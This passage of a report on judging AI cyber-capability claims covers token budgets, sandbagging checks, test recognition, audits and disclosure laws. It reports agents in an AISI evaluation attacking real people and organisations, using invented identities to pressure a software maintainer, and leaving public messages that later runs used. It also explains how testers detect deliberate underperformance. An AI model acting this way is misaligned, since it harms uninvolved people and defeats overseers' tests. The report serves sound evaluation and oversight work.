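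An attacker could afford a run with 13 times the budget AISI allowed. At AISI's 50-million limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, so the larger run would cost less than $800 at the same prices. The attacker needs to pay for only one target, but a tester who wanted ten attempts at each of 100 tasks might have to spend several hundred thousand dollars to learn what the attacker could do.

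#### How budgets change comparisons

A small token budget lowers scores most on long tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a one-week task billions. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones, its 20-hour cyber range, with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI had stopped some older models on that range at 10 million, so their failure to finish is not evidence that they couldn't have finished with a larger budget.

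AISI also measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that length from about 2 hours to about 14. Both figures are correct, but a policymaker who sees only the 2-hour figure will greatly underestimate what the models can do with a larger budget.

The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. In February, AISI estimated that the task length was doubling every 4.7 months, measured with the 2.5-million-token limit. For models released in the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. That difference would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

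#### When a failure means something

Giving a model more tokens doesn't raise its score indefinitely. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. Extra tokens seem to help most when the model can check its own work, such as by running an exploit to see whether it works. Even in hacking, a model can make a mistake early that it can't recover from and waste the rest of its budget.

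Irregular has proposed a measure that accounts for this by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. The cost per success is very high with a tiny budget because hardly any attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that would fail anyway. A tester can use the lowest point to choose a budget for a fair comparison. That budget may be too small to support a claim that a model can't do something, because an attacker with a valuable target may accept a higher cost per success.

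A claim that a model cannot complete a task is more believable if its score stopped rising well below the largest budget tested. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no such plateau for seven models on AISI's two ranges. The tester also needs enough attempts. If a model fails all ten attempts at the largest budget, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate still runs from zero to 31%.

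Tokens are only one part of elicitation. AISI gave the models it tested a tool that condensed their earlier work, and couldn't say precisely how much of the improvement came from such tools and how much from the models. A limit on turns can also lower scores. OpenAI's cap of 300 turns halved GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the newer V8 flaws. Poor prompts, missing tools and remaining refusals lower scores too.

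### Models that recognise a test

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To do this only in tests, it would have to recognise when it was being tested, and some models can find out a lot about their surroundings. In April 2026 AISI reported that, despite its precautions, an open-source agent running in an isolated environment had identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

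A model can recognise a test without underperforming in it, and none of the 2026 evidence described here shows a model deliberately failing a cyber test. The evidence does show that it is hard to establish whether a model believes it is being tested. In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, attacked real people and organisations during an AISI evaluation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models.

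AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behave better in this kind of test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two possible explanations are better training and the models' awareness that they are being evaluated. Either would produce the same clean transcripts, but only better training would make the models safer outside a test.

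Test awareness could lower or raise a model's capability score. The model might underperform in order to appear harmless. It might also treat an attack as harmless and carry it out when it would otherwise refuse, which would help a tester who wanted to see its full ability.

#### How testers look for underperformance

Testers have several ways to look for sandbagging:

- They can change the clues that reveal a test, such as file names or instructions, while keeping the task the same. If the score changes, the clues mattered.
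- They can look for odd patterns, such as a model that fails easy tasks but solves harder ones that require the same skill.
- They can train the model briefly on correct solutions. A large jump after a few examples suggests that the model already had the skill.
- They can read its reasoning for signs of a decision to hold back, although AISI's cheating study shows how much that reasoning can leave out.

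Each of these checks can give a false alarm. A new file name might confuse a model, and a few examples might teach it something new. Researchers therefore test the checks in auditing games, in which one team prepares some models that underperform on purpose and another team tries to identify them. AISI evaluated ten detection methods this way in a study published in December 2025. A report of "no sandbagging" is worth little unless it includes the methods used and how often they catch a model known to be holding back.

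### Tests that are easier or harder than real attacks

Differences between a test and a real attack can help or hinder the model. For example, AISI's ranges have no active defenders, which helps the model because it can set off many alarms and still score as well as a stealthy one.

Suppose an attack on a defended network includes 20 noisy steps, each with a 5% chance that a security team will notice and shut the attack down. A model with a perfect score on the undefended range would then succeed only 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%, of the time. The actual drop might be smaller, because a model that knew about the defenders could work more quietly.

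In April the AI Security Institute planned to build ranges with active monitoring, software that watches each machine for suspicious behaviour, and staff or systems that respond to attacks in real time. It wanted more realistic tests, and it expected undefended ranges to soon become too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (Axios, 2026) quotes a similar warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that tests meant to last for years become saturated within months.

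Without internet access, a model can't inflate its score by finding a published solution. But the lack of access usually hinders the model in other ways, which can make its score too low.

Mistakes in a test's set-up can raise or lower scores. The misconfiguration in Zero Energy made the test easier by giving the models extra access. Other mistakes make a task impossible, which lowers the score and may lead the model to cheat. These errors can't be assumed to cancel out, because their sizes are unknown and they affect different skills.

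### The cost of safe testing

Until the summer of 2026, AISI gave models internet access in its cyber tests so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, describes their review of 122 runs by seven models on two ranges. In ten of them, agents had taken action against real people and organisations.

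AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of a single line of activity by one agent. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

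AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet, so they had not broken out of the test environment. It had also turned off the developers' cyber filters and had not told the models to avoid deceiving people. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task seem impossible within the intended scope. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed.

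The incident also made the test results less reliable. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind, so their runs were not independent. If one run makes the next more likely to succeed, the success rate will overestimate what a model can do alone, and an ordinary confidence interval will be too narrow.

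#### The new rules

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then announced on 1 October in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. By then it had tightened internet access controls, introduced live monitoring of runs and reassessed its test design. AISI had said that the live monitoring should be able to block an action outside the task's scope as it happened. In July, general security monitoring had detected such activity only afterwards. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that such late detection "will not be enough" (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

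On 9 October, Anthropic announced that it had suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Governments have begun to give similar advice. Australian guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns testers not to rely only on prompts or a model's own safeguards, and tells them to limit permissions and rehearse an emergency shutdown.

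#### What the rules take from realism

These precautions are justified because a test of dangerous abilities should not endanger people who never agreed to take part. But they make a failure harder to interpret, because a model that fails offline might have succeeded with the tools and information available to any attacker. A success offline is more convincing than a success with that help, and both Astra models succeeded offline on Zero Energy.

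Testers can recover some of the lost realism by putting copies of common tools and documentation inside the closed network. AISI's original reason for allowing internet access was to let models download tools, so local copies would meet much of that need. They can't cover everything a determined attacker might look up about a particular target.

Live monitoring can also lower scores. The actions in a hacking test would look alarming anywhere else, so a monitor may mistake a legitimate step for a breach of the rules and stop an honest attempt. Counting that run as a failure lowers the score, while dropping it may raise or lower the score, depending on which tasks set off the monitor. Clearer instructions about which targets are allowed have the side effect of making it more obvious to the model that it is in a test.

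Removing internet access also makes new scores hard to compare with earlier ones in a long series of results. A new model that scores lower offline than an older one did with internet access may still be better at hacking. To compare them, a tester would have to run the older model again offline.

### What a report must disclose

AISI has called for evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, which some organisations already do. Readers need similar details about the other faults:

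| Fault | Effect on the score | What the report must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Too high | How many runs involved cheating, who or what checked the transcripts, and how the tester scored those runs |
| Answers in the training data | Too high | When the tasks and solutions became public, and the model's training cutoff |
| Agents sharing work between runs | Usually too high, with too narrow an interval | Whether the tester isolated each run from the others |
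| Small budget | Too low | Limits on tokens, turns, time and money, with scores at several budgets |
| Poor tools or prompts, or refusals | Too low | The harness, the safeguards left on, the number of refusals and any other set-ups tried |
| Deliberate underperformance | Too low | The detection methods used, and how often they catch a model known to be holding back |
| No defenders or penalty for alarms | Too high | Which defences were active, who was watching and whether detection ended a run |
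| No internet access | Usually too low | Which tools and documents the model had instead |
| Runs stopped by a monitor | Usually too low | How many runs it stopped, why, and how the tester scored them |
| Mistakes in the set-up | Either | Known mistakes, the runs they affected and whether anyone had checked that the task was solvable |

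## Audits and legal duties to disclose

Even if a test report discloses all of this, readers still have to trust that the details are accurate and complete. Unlike an evaluation, which tests the model, an audit can check them by comparing what the developer says with records that the public can't see. Someone with access to Mythos Preview could measure how well it finds flaws, but couldn't learn from any test how Anthropic chose the 198 reports behind its claim of thousands of vulnerabilities. An auditor could ask for the list those reports came from.

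### What an auditor could inspect

Several kinds of record would help an auditor check a cyber claim, and outside testers rarely see any of them:

- The full set of findings, including duplicates and rejected ones. With this, the auditor could draw a new sample instead of relying on the findings the company sent for review.
- The sampling procedure, preferably in a version that staff wrote before the reviews began. It would show whether the company picked findings at random, by severity or because they looked convincing.
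- Discarded runs. These would show how many targets and attempts lay behind OpenAI's two successful expert-led trials of GPT-6 Astra.
- Transcripts. These would show whether a person helped, and what OpenAI's experts told Astra when they sent it back to adapt its browser exploit.
- Contracts with reviewers. A firm that earns a fee for each finding it confirms has a reason to be lenient, and a firm that can't publish its disagreements can't correct the company in public.

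To check Anthropic's November total of 37,966 candidates, an auditor could freeze the list on a set date and draw 400 entries at random. Reviewers would judge each entry without seeing the model's severity rating, and the auditor would search the whole list for other entries describing the same flaw. A false entry would score 0 and a real one 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of entries that describe that flaw. Multiplying the average score by 37,966 gives an estimate of the number of distinct, real flaws, so an average of 0.7 would mean about 26,600. The reviews would take about three weeks, and the search for duplicates would add to that.

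### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for such audits. In its definition, outsiders rigorously verify what a developer claims about safety and security, and also assess the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both parts depend on deep but secure access to non-public information. Verification here means confirming whether a specific claim is true, and a disputed count of vulnerabilities needs this kind of check.

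The proposal covers the whole company because an auditor who assesses one system correctly can still misjudge the company's overall risk. A company may have a well-controlled public product and a much riskier research model that few people know about. According to OpenAI, the Hugging Face intrusion six months later came mainly from such a model, which an audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed.

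Brundage and colleagues set out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The cost estimates are very rough. The last column gives the forecasts made in January.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Access | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of the model through an external interface, with safety classifiers on or off; some internal documents about that system | Already, in early pilots |
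| AAL-2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Partial access to the models' internal workings; samples of training and test logs; decision records; staff interviews | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; inspection of hardware, training data and model weights; short-notice visits | Possibly late 2027 |

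At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. They can notice an obvious gap between a policy and the documents that should reflect it, or a dangerous ability that standard tests reveal. The paper's example of an AAL-1 conclusion is that a three-week evaluation found "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". A short test is especially weak evidence for that claim, because AAL-1 can, as the paper itself says, miss capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation.

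AAL-2 is the first level that would help much in checking a vulnerability total or a benchmark score. The auditor repeats some of the company's evaluations and can detect cherry-picked results, but still assumes that the sampled records are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. An AAL-2 audit could confirm that Anthropic had drawn its 198 reports fairly from the list it supplied, but not that the list was complete.

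AAL-3 deals with most of that problem, because the auditor can examine anything and stays for years. The auditor also tracks what the company uses its computing power for, so a large training run would be hard to hide. A few failed hacking attempts use far less computing power and might still escape notice.

At AAL-4, auditors assume that a well-resourced company may be trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from the verification of arms-control treaties. Checking a count of software flaws requires far less, but the standard could matter if governments came to rely on a company's assurance that it had no model above a certain level of danger.

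The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An audit of a single published figure could use AAL-2 methods and should cost much less than a million dollars, because it would cover only a small part of the company. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. Audit findings would lapse when the facts behind them changed. This rule suits a dashboard like Anthropic's, whose totals can fall when the company removes duplicates.

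#### Who pays the auditor

The rules on independence get stricter at each level. An AAL-1 auditor makes only standard conflict-of-interest disclosures. AAL-2 adds cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms. It also requires auditors to earn their revenue from a range of sources and to disclose the terms of each engagement. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit, and an oversight body can inspect it and read the unredacted report. AAL-4 calls for several independently selected teams and probably some government involvement.

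Brundage and colleagues also want standard contract terms, to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They want a nonprofit body to supervise auditors and revoke the accreditation of bad ones, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for the auditors of American public companies.

The proposal's weakness is that the company can still pay the auditor at AAL-1 and AAL-2, the only levels that were feasible or nearly so in January. A firm like Irregular, which calls developers its customers, could probably carry out an AAL-1 audit if it disclosed that relationship. Some of the proposal's 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might do the auditing. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to examine the estimates of demand and cost more closely, but it doesn't weaken the account of what each level would miss.

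No developer appears to have published an AAL-2 audit since January, or an audit at any level of a vulnerability total. In its investigation of Anthropic's testing incidents, METR had close to the access that an AAL-2 audit requires, but it examined how the models behaved rather than their hacking skill. OpenAI's pilot of embedded assessments doesn't cover hacking skill either.

### Promises that are hard to audit

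An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises only if those promises are specific. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the safety policies of twelve AI companies, the kind of document in which OpenAI defines its High and Critical levels. They scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published the supporting quotations and their reasoning for all 780 scores so that others could check them.

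Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't come only from judging a young industry by the standards of older ones.

Oversight was among the weakest areas. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, in which a separate in-house team checks whether staff follow the company's rules. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. OpenAI's use of "many" and "hardened" has the same problem. Many policies also use the phrase "may consider" for steps such as pausing development, and an auditor could hardly ever find that a company had broken such a promise.

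Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, which may differ from what they do. A company would get no credit for publishing its test results and letting outsiders repeat its tests if it had not promised to, but it could score well on commitments it ignored. The study is therefore better evidence of how little outsiders can hold companies to than of how carefully the companies behave.

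### What the law requires

None of the laws in force in December 2026 would have required Anthropic to publish the sample behind its April total. The table also includes agreements and bills that have no legal force.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Outside checking | Would it have forced disclosure of the sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A voluntary way to comply with binding duties in the AI Act | Independent evaluators test models, with exceptions | At most a few examples, to the regulator |
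| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers report how far third-party evaluators were involved | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No audit | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Annual independent audit | No, though an auditor might see it |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed on 29 September 2026 | An outside auditor assesses internal controls | No |
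| FRONTIER Act | A bill before the House | Licensed organisations assess the largest developers | Probably not to the public |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A discussion draft that the company says it will revise | Registered evaluators assess developers and models | Probably not to the public |

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing the Act's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test these models. They can skip this testing if a model is at least as safe as one that has already passed assessment, or if they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none.

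Signatories also send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. This comes closer than any American law to requiring a fair sample. But five samples are too few to estimate the share of valid findings precisely. Even if all five were valid, the exact 95% confidence interval would run from 48% to 100%. The public would see a summary at most. Anthropic could also argue that a search for bugs in other people's software was not an evaluation of the model's risks.

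#### California and New York

California's SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic announced its total. Under the law, a large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. One sentence naming an evaluator might meet the last requirement. The developer doesn't have to say how many findings the evaluator saw or who chose them, and it can redact details to protect cybersecurity.

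The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, broadly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A greatly inflated count of vulnerabilities might break this rule, but only if a court treated it as a statement about catastrophic risk. A developer that breaks its own safety framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

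New York's amended RAISE Act follows much the same template. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither state requires an independent audit.

#### Illinois and the states that followed

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, the act that the governor signed on 6 July makes these developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer has had to undergo an audit under it yet. In *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, MS Law Group expects most of the act's operational requirements to begin by 2028.

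A compliance auditor would check whether the developer had assessed risks and followed its framework as the act requires. If the developer had used a vulnerability total in its risk assessment, the auditor might well ask for the underlying sample. A total that appeared only in a blog post would probably fall outside the audit. The act has rules on publishing audit results, but readers would not learn from a published finding of compliance how the company had chosen 198 reports.

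Other states have started by looking at how to regulate auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California measures from 2026. SB 813 sets up working groups to write standards for auditing organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry and bars unregistered firms from offering AI audits. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. The coalition, which advised legislators on several of these bills, is enthusiastic about them. The measures would help keep out unqualified firms, but they don't yet specify which claims an auditor must check.

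#### The White House accord

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with President Trump in September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company agreed to have an "independent external auditor" assess whether its internal controls work and a board committee review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which implies that it is not legally enforceable.

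The accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Her firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right about the gap. The promised audits also concern safeguards, so a company could pass one while publishing a badly inflated account of what its model can do.

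#### The federal bills

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July with four co-sponsors. According to BillTrack50, it would require licensed "independent verification organizations" to continually assess whether the largest developers' safety frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risks. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders restricting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An assessor might examine the number of vulnerabilities a model had found as evidence of such a risk, but it would focus mainly on the company's precautions.

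The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws that impose new risk transparency and auditing duties, including those of California, New York and Illinois. It is unlikely to pass in this Congress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. If the Act doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

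An earlier draft, from June, would have required audits twice a year and, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, protected auditors from legal liability. Such protection makes it easier for an auditor to publish unfavourable findings about a rich client. It also protects an auditor who carelessly publishes favourable ones, so it needs to be paired with another penalty for poor work, such as the loss of a licence.

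#### The dispute over licensing

Anthropic privately circulated its own draft bill in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October. The draft does not provide for licences. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and AI companies could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

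Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. He quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". That seems likely, because the audited company would choose and pay the auditor. A ban on payment by results does not help much if the auditor hopes to be hired again the next year.

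Evaluators should be licensed rather than just registered, because registration would leave them without any standards and Congress would have to pass another law to correct that mistake. Registration could start quickly, while a licensing system might take years to set up and might approve only a few firms. A government that controls licences could also use them to reward or punish particular companies. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after being targeted by a "capricious executive branch". These worries justify deadlines for licensing decisions and a right to appeal to a court.

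Anthropic's head of federal affairs has said the company will revise the draft's language on overriding state laws, and suggested that future proposals would address some of the other criticisms. Under either bill, a competent evaluator might ask how Anthropic chose its 198 reports, but a licensed evaluator would have more to lose by not asking.

### Cost, expertise and conflicts of interest

Industry critics of the June draft complained of an "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Expense is a weak objection for the companies concerned. The Illinois law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and even a $600,000 AAL-1 audit would cost a company of that size about 0.12% of one year's revenue. Delaying a release and taking up senior security staff's time could cost more. The expense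 would be a much greater burden for smaller developers, which is a good reason to match the depth of an audit to the risk.

The shortage of qualified people is more serious. Someone who can tell whether a browser exploit is new and severe may know nothing about auditing a company, and Desai notes that neither kind of expertise is enough alone. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialist subcontractors. This is difficult for cyber claims because many of the best specialists already work for AI developers. For example, the six firms that reviewed most of Anthropic's findings by May couldn't credibly audit their own verdicts and would be awkward choices for auditing the company as a whole.

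Transparency Coalition argues that auditors stake their reputation on their work and cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But the fear of such a collapse did not prevent the bad audit, so a supervisory body that repeats some audits would be a better safeguard. Checks of a vulnerability total are easy to repeat because a second team can draw a new sample from the same frozen list.

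### Checking secret flaws

Developers have good reason to guard their lists of unpatched flaws, since a leak could give attackers thousands of new targets. But Anthropic already shares such details with the outside firms that review its findings. Sharing them with an auditor too would add some risk, though the auditor would need only a few hundred randomly chosen findings and could publish only totals and rates.

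The auditor could also work inside the company's offices on monitored computers, so that no details leave the building. Brundage and colleagues compare this to the "clean rooms" used in mergers, where a separate team examines a rival's secrets without passing them on. They also suggest dividing the material among auditors so that none of them sees all of it.

Another approach is to run the test inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip that keeps data hidden even from the computer's owner. Anthropic and the UK's AISI have tried this with PySyft, a tool that lets each side keep its material private from the other, but only on small systems not in commercial use. To check a claimed software flaw, the enclave could run the program on a secret input, detect the crash and sign a statement of the result. Outsiders would have to trust the chip's maker and the checking program.

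#### Proving a flaw without revealing it

Cryptography can remove even that need for trust in the hardware. A published hash shows that a report existed on a certain date, while a zero-knowledge proof can show that the flaw itself exists. The proof works roughly like this:

1. The developer names the exact version of the program and defines a failure, such as writing outside the memory that the program has reserved.
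2. Software turns the rules for running the program into a very large set of equations. A record of a run satisfies them only if the program really would take those steps and end in the failure.
3. The developer runs the program on the secret input that triggers the flaw. It then uses the record of that run to build a proof that it knows a solution to the equations.
4. An outsider checks the proof. A developer without a working input has only a negligible chance of passing, and the outsider doesn't learn what the input is.

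Cryptographers have done this for old flaws, including Heartbleed, a vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL. Interest in using such methods for AI is growing. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, reports in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss zero-knowledge proofs, secure hardware and other ways to produce evidence about AI systems without giving outsiders unrestricted access.

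The method takes a lot of computation for a program as large as a browser, because the equations must cover every step of the run. It also suits memory errors much better than logic errors, where people may disagree about what counts as a failure. Naming the program and version shows attackers where to look, and capable models have made looking much easier. The developer could prove that a flaw exists somewhere in a list of programs without saying which one, but the equations would then have to cover every program on the list.

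Like a hash, a proof doesn't show that the flaw was new to the maintainer or that a model found it without help. Two proofs may also concern the same flaw, since many inputs can trigger one bug. A company could use the technique to support a claim that it has a working exploit for a particular product. To support a claim to have found thousands of flaws, it would do better to let an auditor examine a random sample.

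## What evidence should be required for each kind of claim

No law now in force specifies how much evidence a developer's cyber claim needs to be credible, so readers have to set their own standard. Published criteria help only in part. Most of them concern the tester's disclosure or independence, so a test can fully satisfy them and still be weak evidence for a particular claim.

The evidence required for each kind of claim should depend on how that claim could be false. Duplicates can inflate a total, memorized answers can inflate a score, and an unreported hint can make work done with human help look autonomous. The minimums below are proposals based on the faults found in the 2026 evidence.

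| Claim | Least evidence that should earn credit | What would strengthen it | What should not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A total of vulnerabilities | Outside review of a random sample from a fixed list, a stated error rate and removal of duplicates | Later patches, and severity ratings from maintainers | Candidate counts, or the share judged valid among findings the company selected |
| A benchmark score | The model version, safeguards, tools, budget, attempts and scoring rule, with tasks newer than the training data | Results for each task, and a rerun by outsiders | A perfect score on old public tasks, or comparisons between different set-ups |
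| An attack without human help | Outside confirmation on a current copy of the target, and a record of every message people sent the model | The number of attempts and targets, and the maintainer's confirmation that the flaw was new | The finished exploit alone, or the model's own account |
| A threshold reached | A result for each term in the written definition | An outside test of the same condition, and a prior statement of what would have led to a lower rating | A looser paraphrase of the definition |
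| A threshold not reached | Failures with safeguards off and a large budget, on tasks known to be solvable | Attempts by several teams, checks for deliberate underperformance and an expiry date | Refusals, a handful of failures or a lack of known attacks |

### Totals

In *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing*, a briefing for company boards, Ottenheimer (2026), a critic of Anthropic, sets a stricter standard. Ottenheimer tells buyers to require reproduction steps and "verified, fixed CVEs" from any AI security vendor instead of counts of findings.

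This is a good test of a single finding, but for a total it is both too strict and too lenient. Vendors can't safely publish reproduction steps for unpatched flaws, and 200 well-documented CVE records don't show whether another 30,000 candidates are real. Reviewers can address both problems by examining a random sample of the findings in confidence and publishing only the rates.

Ottenheimer compares 75 fixes with 23,019 findings, but Anthropic had reported only 1,596 of those findings to maintainers, so 23,019 is the wrong denominator for a fix rate. An auditor could avoid this problem by reporting all the sampled findings to maintainers and tracking them for six months. The shares patched, rejected or ignored would then be a fair estimate for the whole list.

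The error rate should separate findings that are not real bugs from real bugs that maintainers do not consider vulnerabilities. In curl's November batch, 91% of the reports described something worth fixing and 11% described a vulnerability. A developer that publishes only the share of findings that are real bugs has supported a count of bugs, but not a count of vulnerabilities.

### Benchmark scores

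STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, already covers most of the details in the table. This report adds the requirement for new tasks. Astra scored 100% on old V8 flaws and 39.0% on recent ones, which is enough to justify the requirement even though the two tests used different scoring.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors free to define their own metrics rather than validate methods the company has already chosen. That freedom is right for an audit, but requiring an audit of this kind for every published score would be too much. For a score on a public benchmark, an outsider could rerun a random selection of tasks. Rerunning 50 of ExploitGym's 869 challenges would take about 6% of the work of a full run, and comparing the results with the reported ones task by task would expose a large discrepancy.

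A score should also count as evidence only for the skill it measures, consistent with OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators. In April, *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) said that AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview backed up Anthropic's claim that the model was exceptionally good at identifying vulnerabilities. But AISI had tested the model's skill at attacking, not the accuracy of its vulnerability reports.

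### Attacks without human help

One confirmed success is enough, so the minimum evidence should not include a success rate. A success rate becomes necessary if the developer also claims that the attack is cheap or reliable. The record of human messages matters much more, because a single sentence from an expert can save a model days of searching.

A claim that the model discovered the flaw also requires checking whether a fix was already public. The FreeBSD flaw that Carlini and colleagues showcased may be an exception to their argument that a model can't have memorised a zero-day. According to Ottenheimer, the faulty code came from the University of Michigan, MIT fixed it in 2007, and FreeBSD imported the unfixed version in 2008. FreeBSD's maintainers did not know about the flaw, but the public fix could have been in the model's training data.

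Ottenheimer concludes that the model recalled the flaw rather than discovering it. That is possible, but an old fix in the training data doesn't prove that the model used it. The transcript might show whether it did. Before crediting a model with a discovery, a reviewer should search for earlier fixes in related code. Whether the model recalled the flaw or discovered it makes little difference to the danger, because a model that can match forgotten fixes to unpatched software is very useful to an attacker.

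### Testing the "Critical" rating of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Critical rating is a claim about a threshold, so each result has to be compared with the definition. Its zero-day condition concerns exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems", and its end-to-end condition concerns novel attacks on "hardened targets". Three sets of tests bear on the rating:

| | OpenAI's expert-led trials | Irregular's FrontierCyber tests | AISI's Zero Energy |
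|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A browser and an operating-system kernel | 226 challenges on real products | A simulated company network |
| Result for GPT-6 Astra | Working exploits for both | 86 solved, none on a "fully hardened" target | Solved in all 11 completed runs |
| Resources | Source code, web access and up to 64 subagents | No public internet access | No internet access, but extra internal access by mistake |
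| Apparent meaning of "hardened" | Has the protections of the public release | Not defined | Designed against likely attacks and reviewed by experts |
| Condition it bears on | Zero-day | Zero-day | End-to-end |
| Term with the weakest support | "Many" | "Hardened" | "End-to-end" |

#### Do the results conflict?

Irregular's finding concerns individual products and AISI's result concerns a whole network, so they do not conflict. AISI calls its target "threat-modelled" and "security design reviewed". These terms describe how people planned and checked the network, not how well each program on it could withstand an exploit.

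Irregular's finding is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's trials, since both concern individual products. In OpenAI's browser trial, Astra escaped the sandbox, which Irregular had turned off in its own browser challenge.

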